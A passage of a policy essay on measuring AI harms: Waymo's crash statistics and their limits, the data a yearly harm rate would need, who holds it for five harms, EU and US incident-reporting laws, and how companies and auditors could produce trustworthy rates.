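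*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that nearly half of the company's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger, so there was often nobody inside to be injured. An empty car can still injure a pedestrian or another driver, and Waymo counts those injuries. Its airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with an airbag deployment are down by the same 82%. But empty miles do affect the rate for someone who wants to know the risk of a trip. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, there would be about 1.35 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, which is twice the published rate but still 64% below the human benchmark.

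The results apply only to the places and types of road where Waymo has driven. Its cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. Waymo also excludes freeways from both its own data and the human data because it has driven too few miles on them. Freeways have fewer junctions and pedestrians but higher speeds, so a good record on city streets is weak evidence of safety on freeways. If Waymo later combined city and freeway driving, its overall crash rate could fall simply because freeways have fewer crashes per mile. Reporting a separate rate for each road type would avoid this.

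Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, and at that rate we would expect about three over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would have one or none about 15% of the time. Waymo therefore groups deaths with serious injuries, and also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a simulation can't include failures that nobody has thought of. Driverless cars also share software, so one bad update could affect thousands at once.

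Waymo's results also can't be used to judge its competitors. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise cars and 10 by Zoox cars, but it couldn't calculate a rate for either company because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage. NHTSA also expects about 3,700 reports a year about driver-assistance systems, and those don't include mileage either.

Finally, a car can do harm without hitting anything. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays rarely appear in the federal data, because the order defines a crash as a physical impact. NHTSA has also declined to require reports of near misses. A patient who dies because an ambulance came late would not change Waymo's crash rate, so the 82% doesn't measure all the harm its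 cars do or prevent.

### What made the measurement possible

This measurement was possible in large part because crashes are easy to detect, which has little to do with AI. A crash happens at a definite time and place, it usually leaves damage and a witness, and the car's sensors record it. An airbag deploys whether or not anyone complains, so the number of deployments, unlike the number of fraud reports, doesn't depend on public awareness of AI.

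The law also sets a written definition of a reportable crash and penalties for not reporting, which keep the share of crashes that get reported high. When NHTSA changed the definition in 2025, it published the new wording and the date of the change, so analysts could estimate the effect. No one is required to report incidents to news-based trackers, which is one reason the AI Incident Database matched California's collision records so poorly.

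Police had also been recording crashes by human drivers for decades, and states had been estimating how far people drive, so researchers already had an estimate of what would happen without driverless cars. Because NHTSA publishes individual crash reports, IIHS could exclude most of them as too minor and calculate its own crash rate from the rest.

No national rule requires companies to report mileage. Waymo chose to publish its own, so we can say with some confidence that its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same kinds of street. But the apparent 42% fall in the industry's overall crash rate relies on a guess about its total mileage.

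## The missing data and who could supply it

For driverless cars, a regulator collects crash reports, the largest company publishes its mileage, and researchers know roughly how often human drivers crash. For most other AI harms, at least two of these three kinds of data are missing. Much of the missing data exists, but the organisations that see the harm seldom see how much people use the system.

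### What a yearly statistic needs

A credible yearly figure for one harm in one country would need:

1. a monitoring question and case definition that stay the same, or a year of counting under both versions when they change;
2. an event count that doesn't depend on who chooses to complain, or a regular estimate of the share who do;
3. exposure for the same people and period, split by age and any other group whose risk differs;
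4. a comparison that shows how much of the harm would have happened without AI;
5. a margin of error, a record of revisions and a publication date fixed in advance, so that nobody can wait for a good year.

The first three are enough for a harm rate, and the fourth is what turns it into net harm.

Mengesha and colleagues grade the evidence for each number in four tiers. The best is direct measurement by an authoritative source, followed by an estimate that combines partial sources, and then a range from experts. In the fourth tier, the analyst gives no estimate because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. A trend gets the grade of its weakest number, so a perfect count of injuries doesn't raise the grade if the amount of use is a guess.

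### Who holds the data for five harms

| Harm | Event count | Exposure | Test of causation | Who holds the data | Present gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-related self-harm | Self-harm treated in hospital; bad replies in a random sample of conversations | Users and hours, by age and country | Linked records of users and similar non-users, or a safeguard given to a random half of users | Chatbot companies, hospitals, coroners | Nobody routinely links use to injuries |
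| AI-enabled fraud | Victims and losses from a yearly survey, by type of fraud | Adults in the population; scam attempts | Comparison with frauds that AI hardly makes cheaper | Survey agencies, banks, phone companies, advertising platforms | Attempts are unknown, and the FBI's AI label is loose and new |
| Sexual deepfakes | People depicted, from a survey of victims | People in each age group; images that the tools produce | Comparison with fakes made by older methods | Schools, hotlines, makers of image tools | No register of use and no agreed unit |
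| Clinical AI errors | Injuries found by reviewing a random sample of patient records | AI-assisted decisions | Controlled comparison with unassisted care | Hospitals and suppliers of record software | Most records don't flag AI-assisted decisions |
| Wrongful arrests | Arrests after a facial-recognition match in which the person was later cleared | Searches, and arrests that followed a match | Review of each file for other evidence; comparison with arrests based on witnesses | Police, prosecutors, courts | No systematic count of state and local searches |

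Of the five data gaps, the one on wrongful arrests should be the easiest to fill, because police forces could record both the searches and the arrests. Mengesha and colleagues asked about 2024 and 2025 but could find harm counts only for 2022 to 2024. Even a complete log would need revising for years, because courts can take that long to clear someone.

To measure self-harm, someone has to join chatbot companies' records of conversations with hospitals' records of injuries, because the companies can't see what a person did after a conversation and hospitals rarely see the conversation. Company figures alone also won't cover the whole market. As of May 2026, Google hadn't released the share of Gemini users who have conversations about suicide or self-harm, although Gemini was the second-largest chatbot.

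Surveys could supply some of the exposure figures without help from companies. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support, and an earlier one in which 12% of US teenagers used AI companions for emotional support. In a third survey, 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share in 2024. Only the third gives a trend, and health information is too broad a subject for this purpose. Asking adults and teenagers the same question about emotional support every year would give a much better denominator.

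Insurers are another possible source, since they record claims and can ask customers how much they use AI. But Santoro notes that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI-related claims. Insurers that exclude those claims will stop collecting data on them.

### What the reporting laws will produce

Several laws now require companies to report AI incidents to a government.

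| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | To whom | Must totals be published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for widespread harm | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office | No |
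| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches, loss of control | State Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of such models | Similar to California | State government | No, according to Mengesha and colleagues |

"High-risk" is a legal category that covers a list of uses, such as hiring, policing and credit, and AI in some regulated products. Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* summarises the deadlines in Article 73. A provider must report an incident once it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. In some cases the limit is two days. Article 72 also requires providers to monitor how their systems perform after sale.

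Both duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus has made the date unclear. The amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones the rules on which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The postponement doesn't mention Articles 72 and 73, which contain the two duties and are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists both duties as applying to some products since 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for incident reporting too. The bank's reading is more plausible, because a duty on providers of high-risk systems can hardly apply before the rules that define "high-risk"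 do.

Once reporting starts, the number of reports will probably rise for reasons unrelated to harm. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the reporting duty covered 10% of the systems in use at first and 40% two years later, as providers replaced old products, reports would quadruple even if no system became more dangerous.

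Preparations are also behind schedule. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the final guidance on Article 73, due in August 2025, was still unpublished in July 2026. At that point the Commission listed contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those were provisional.

The duty on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, already applies. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates the rules from August 2025 and their enforcement from August 2026. Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the law firm BCLP, the code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

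These rules cover the five harms in the earlier table unevenly. A general chatbot isn't on the list of high-risk uses, but a user's death could be reportable under the general-purpose rules if the company accepts that its model contributed. Police facial recognition is on the list, so a wrongful arrest could count as a breach of fundamental rights. Criminals who use AI for fraud won't report themselves. Injuries from AI medical devices will mostly stay out of the total, because a clause reproduced by activeMind.legal limits reports about such devices to breaches of fundamental rights. Separate EU rules on medical devices cover the injuries. The amended Act bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material from 2 December 2026, which may reduce the harm from sexual deepfakes but won't produce a count of it.

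None of these European reports can yield a harm rate, because nobody has to report how much people use the systems. Mengesha and colleagues add that the reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. Article 72 comes closest because it requires providers to collect data continuously, but it doesn't specify how to analyse the data. The Commission has to issue a template for the monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Providers would have the numerator and denominator of a rate if the template required the number of decisions a system made and the number of people affected, but the amended text doesn't require the template to include these figures.

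The American laws have much higher thresholds. In California, a catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Mengesha and colleagues state that neither the California nor the New York law requires public disclosure. That is true of individual reports in California, but SB 53 also requires the state to produce the yearly summary. The first summaries may well contain no incidents. By the rule of three, a year without any is compatible with an underlying rate of up to three a year, even if companies report everything. Summaries with no incidents could therefore be mistaken for evidence of safety for a long time, and they would contain no information about the five harms.

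Few other countries have comparable rules. Mengesha and colleagues found none as of May 2026, but this depends on what counts as an incident. China has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government since 2023, but a count of those reports would reflect the censors' priorities as much as harm to users. In the United States, a bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and set out a path to federal incident reporting, starting with voluntary reporting.

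### Reporting for learning and reporting for measurement

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries, from aviation to pesticides, to see how AI reporting might work. They identify seven choices that a designer has to make:

- whether the aim is to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable
- who files the reports and who receives them
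- whether the reports concern safety, security or rights
- whether they include near misses and hazards or only actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- whether reporters stay anonymous
- what happens to a report afterwards

Whether a reporting system aims to learn from mistakes or to punish them affects most of its other design choices. Few systems manage both, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer their mistakes. American aviation therefore has separate systems. Pilots and others can report safety problems to NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use them to punish anyone. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. A similar scheme for railways attracted only 23 of 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as willing to report as airlines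 are, because developers compete fiercely and already withhold technical information.

None of the seven choices concerns exposure, and a system designed for learning is a poor source of trends. If pilots come to trust NASA more, they will send more reports even if flights are just as safe. Measuring a trend requires knowing what share of events is reported, and aviation has an example of that too. A study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft estimated that 91% reached the regulator's database. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that other sources had also reported. Repeating such a study every few years would show whether a change in the total came from the number of collisions or from the share reported.

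Near misses could help show whether harms are declining when the harms themselves are too rare to test. One health care estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, a hospital with one injury a year could have 300 near misses, easily enough to detect a halving. But near misses would have to rise and fall with injuries, and staff would have to keep reporting the same share of them, which is harder when nobody was hurt.

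Companies' complaint records may be more useful than a new government hotline. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. For a chatbot, the service provider is usually the company that runs it.

Each tracker and agency describes incidents in its own way. The OECD's common reporting framework gives them shared fields, which make it easier to combine reports from several countries and remove duplicates. But a form about a single event can't show how many times the system worked without harming anyone, so exposure data has to come from another source.

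### What companies could publish

A chatbot company already has most of what it needs to publish a rate of harmful replies. Each quarter, it could report users, conversations and hours by country and age group, and note any change in how it counts them. It could then draw a random sample of conversations and have a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, flag the harmful ones. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, detecting a halving between two years takes about 490,000 conversations from each year. Detecting a fall of a fifth takes about 3.5 million from each, which is still a small sample for a product with a billion users.

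The classifier has to stay fixed, or its errors can create a trend. In this invented example, each sample has a million conversations, of which 500 are harmful in both years:

| | Harmful conversations found | False alarms | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's sample, old classifier | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| This year's sample, new classifier | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Last year's sample, new classifier | 400 | 50 | 450 |

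A company that published the first two rows would report a 25% fall. Re-scoring last year's sample, as in the third row, shows no change. The company should be free to replace a bad classifier with a better one, but each time it does, it should re-score the old data and publish both series.

An outside auditor also needs to know what the classifier misses. In the example, the new classifier misses 100 harmful conversations among the almost one million it doesn't flag. An auditor who read 1,000 of those at random would probably find none. A better method is to sample from the 10,000 unflagged conversations that a second, more sensitive filter rates most likely to be harmful. If nearly all the misses are among them, a random 1,000 would contain about ten, which is enough for a rough estimate.

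To estimate injuries rather than bad replies, researchers would still need to link the data to hospital records, with consent or a legal basis for doing so.

### When one company supplies both numbers

A company that produces both the harm count and the exposure can lower its rate without making its product safer. Suppose it had 1,000 harms in a billion conversations last year. This year it adopts a narrower definition that excludes a fifth of the cases, and starts to count automated sessions as conversations, which adds a quarter to the total. The rate falls from 1 per million to

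800 / 1,250 = 0.64 per million

That is a 36% fall, and every figure behind it could be accurate. The company might have good technical reasons for both changes. It could also mislead readers with correct numbers by tracking ten harms and reporting only the three that improved. Across an industry, the companies with the worst rates have the most reason to publish nothing.

An auditor with access to the logs could deal with some of this by drawing the sample, checking that the definitions hadn't changed and recalculating the rate under last year's rules. The auditor would need the right to publish an unfavourable result, and ideally someone other than the company would choose and pay them. The AI Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office some of the necessary powers over systems such as ChatGPT, where one company makes both the model and the product. The office can order access, make a company keep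 data, and appoint independent auditors. However, it can use these powers, and what it collects with them, only to enforce the Act.

A statistical agency would go further, because it would choose the questions and publish the answers every year, even when they were unwelcome. It could add up figures from competing companies and link them to health records that no company should see. American law already restricts data that agencies collect under a pledge of confidentiality to statistical uses, so companies would have less reason to fear being fined for reporting honestly. But an agency can't count what companies never record, and it depends on public money, which can disappear, as the case of NEISS shows. For the five harms here, the best arrangement is probably for an agency to set the definitions and for auditors to check the companies' figures against them.

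### Objections

Privacy is the most serious concern, because conversations about suicide are among the most sensitive records a company has. Most of the proposed statistics don't require anyone to release a conversation. The company can run the classifier itself, let auditors read a small sample in a secure room, and publish only totals. Re-scoring old conversations with a new classifier is harder, because the company has to keep conversations that users may expect it to delete. It could instead run the old and new classifiers on this year's sample and use the ratio of their results to adjust last year's figure. This requires no old conversations, but it works less well if the subjects people discuss have changed. Breaking figures down by age also creates a privacy problem, because companies would have to ask for users' ages or guess them.

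Cost is a weaker objection for large companies than for hospitals and small firms. NEISS covers a whole country for about $9.4 million a year, and the largest AI companies could easily afford to classify a few million conversations. Hospitals would have to change their record systems. Small developers have few staff to spare, so exempting companies below a certain size would help them. Duplicate reporting requirements can also waste a lot of effort. Wei and Heim cite a government review that found at least 45 American requirements to report cybersecurity incidents across 22 federal agencies. A single yearly report would be cheaper than a separate form for every regulator.

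Companies may also say that detailed usage figures are trade secrets. Several already choose to announce their global user numbers, so the total can't be very secret. Figures by country, age and product are more sensitive. An agency could publish these only as totals for the whole industry. But if only two companies offer a product, each could subtract its own figures from the total and learn the other's. The agency would then have to combine that product with a larger category or delay publication.

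The hardest objection to answer is that measuring harm can discourage companies from looking for it. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that a company's written record of harm can become evidence against it in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. That could make products safer, but it would keep the data out of any public statistic. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, where agreement is easier, but such a system would leave out most of the five harms in the table.

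McGregor also tells company lawyers that their technologies are broadly getting safer, and that incident reporting is the best way to measure and support this. But incident reports can't show whether safety is improving without data on exposure, meaning how much the systems are used, and anyone measuring safety shouldn't assume from the start that it is improving.

Legal protection is one way to address the fear of lawsuits. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Physicians may not act as they said they would, and broad secrecy would also make it harder for injured people to prove their case. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the yearly totals but let courts obtain the underlying conversations. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European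 Commission has made clear that filing a report under the Act isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

A compulsory random sample is better, because the company no longer decides whether to look for harm. But the rules must leave little room for interpretation. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their laws on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the attackers had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.
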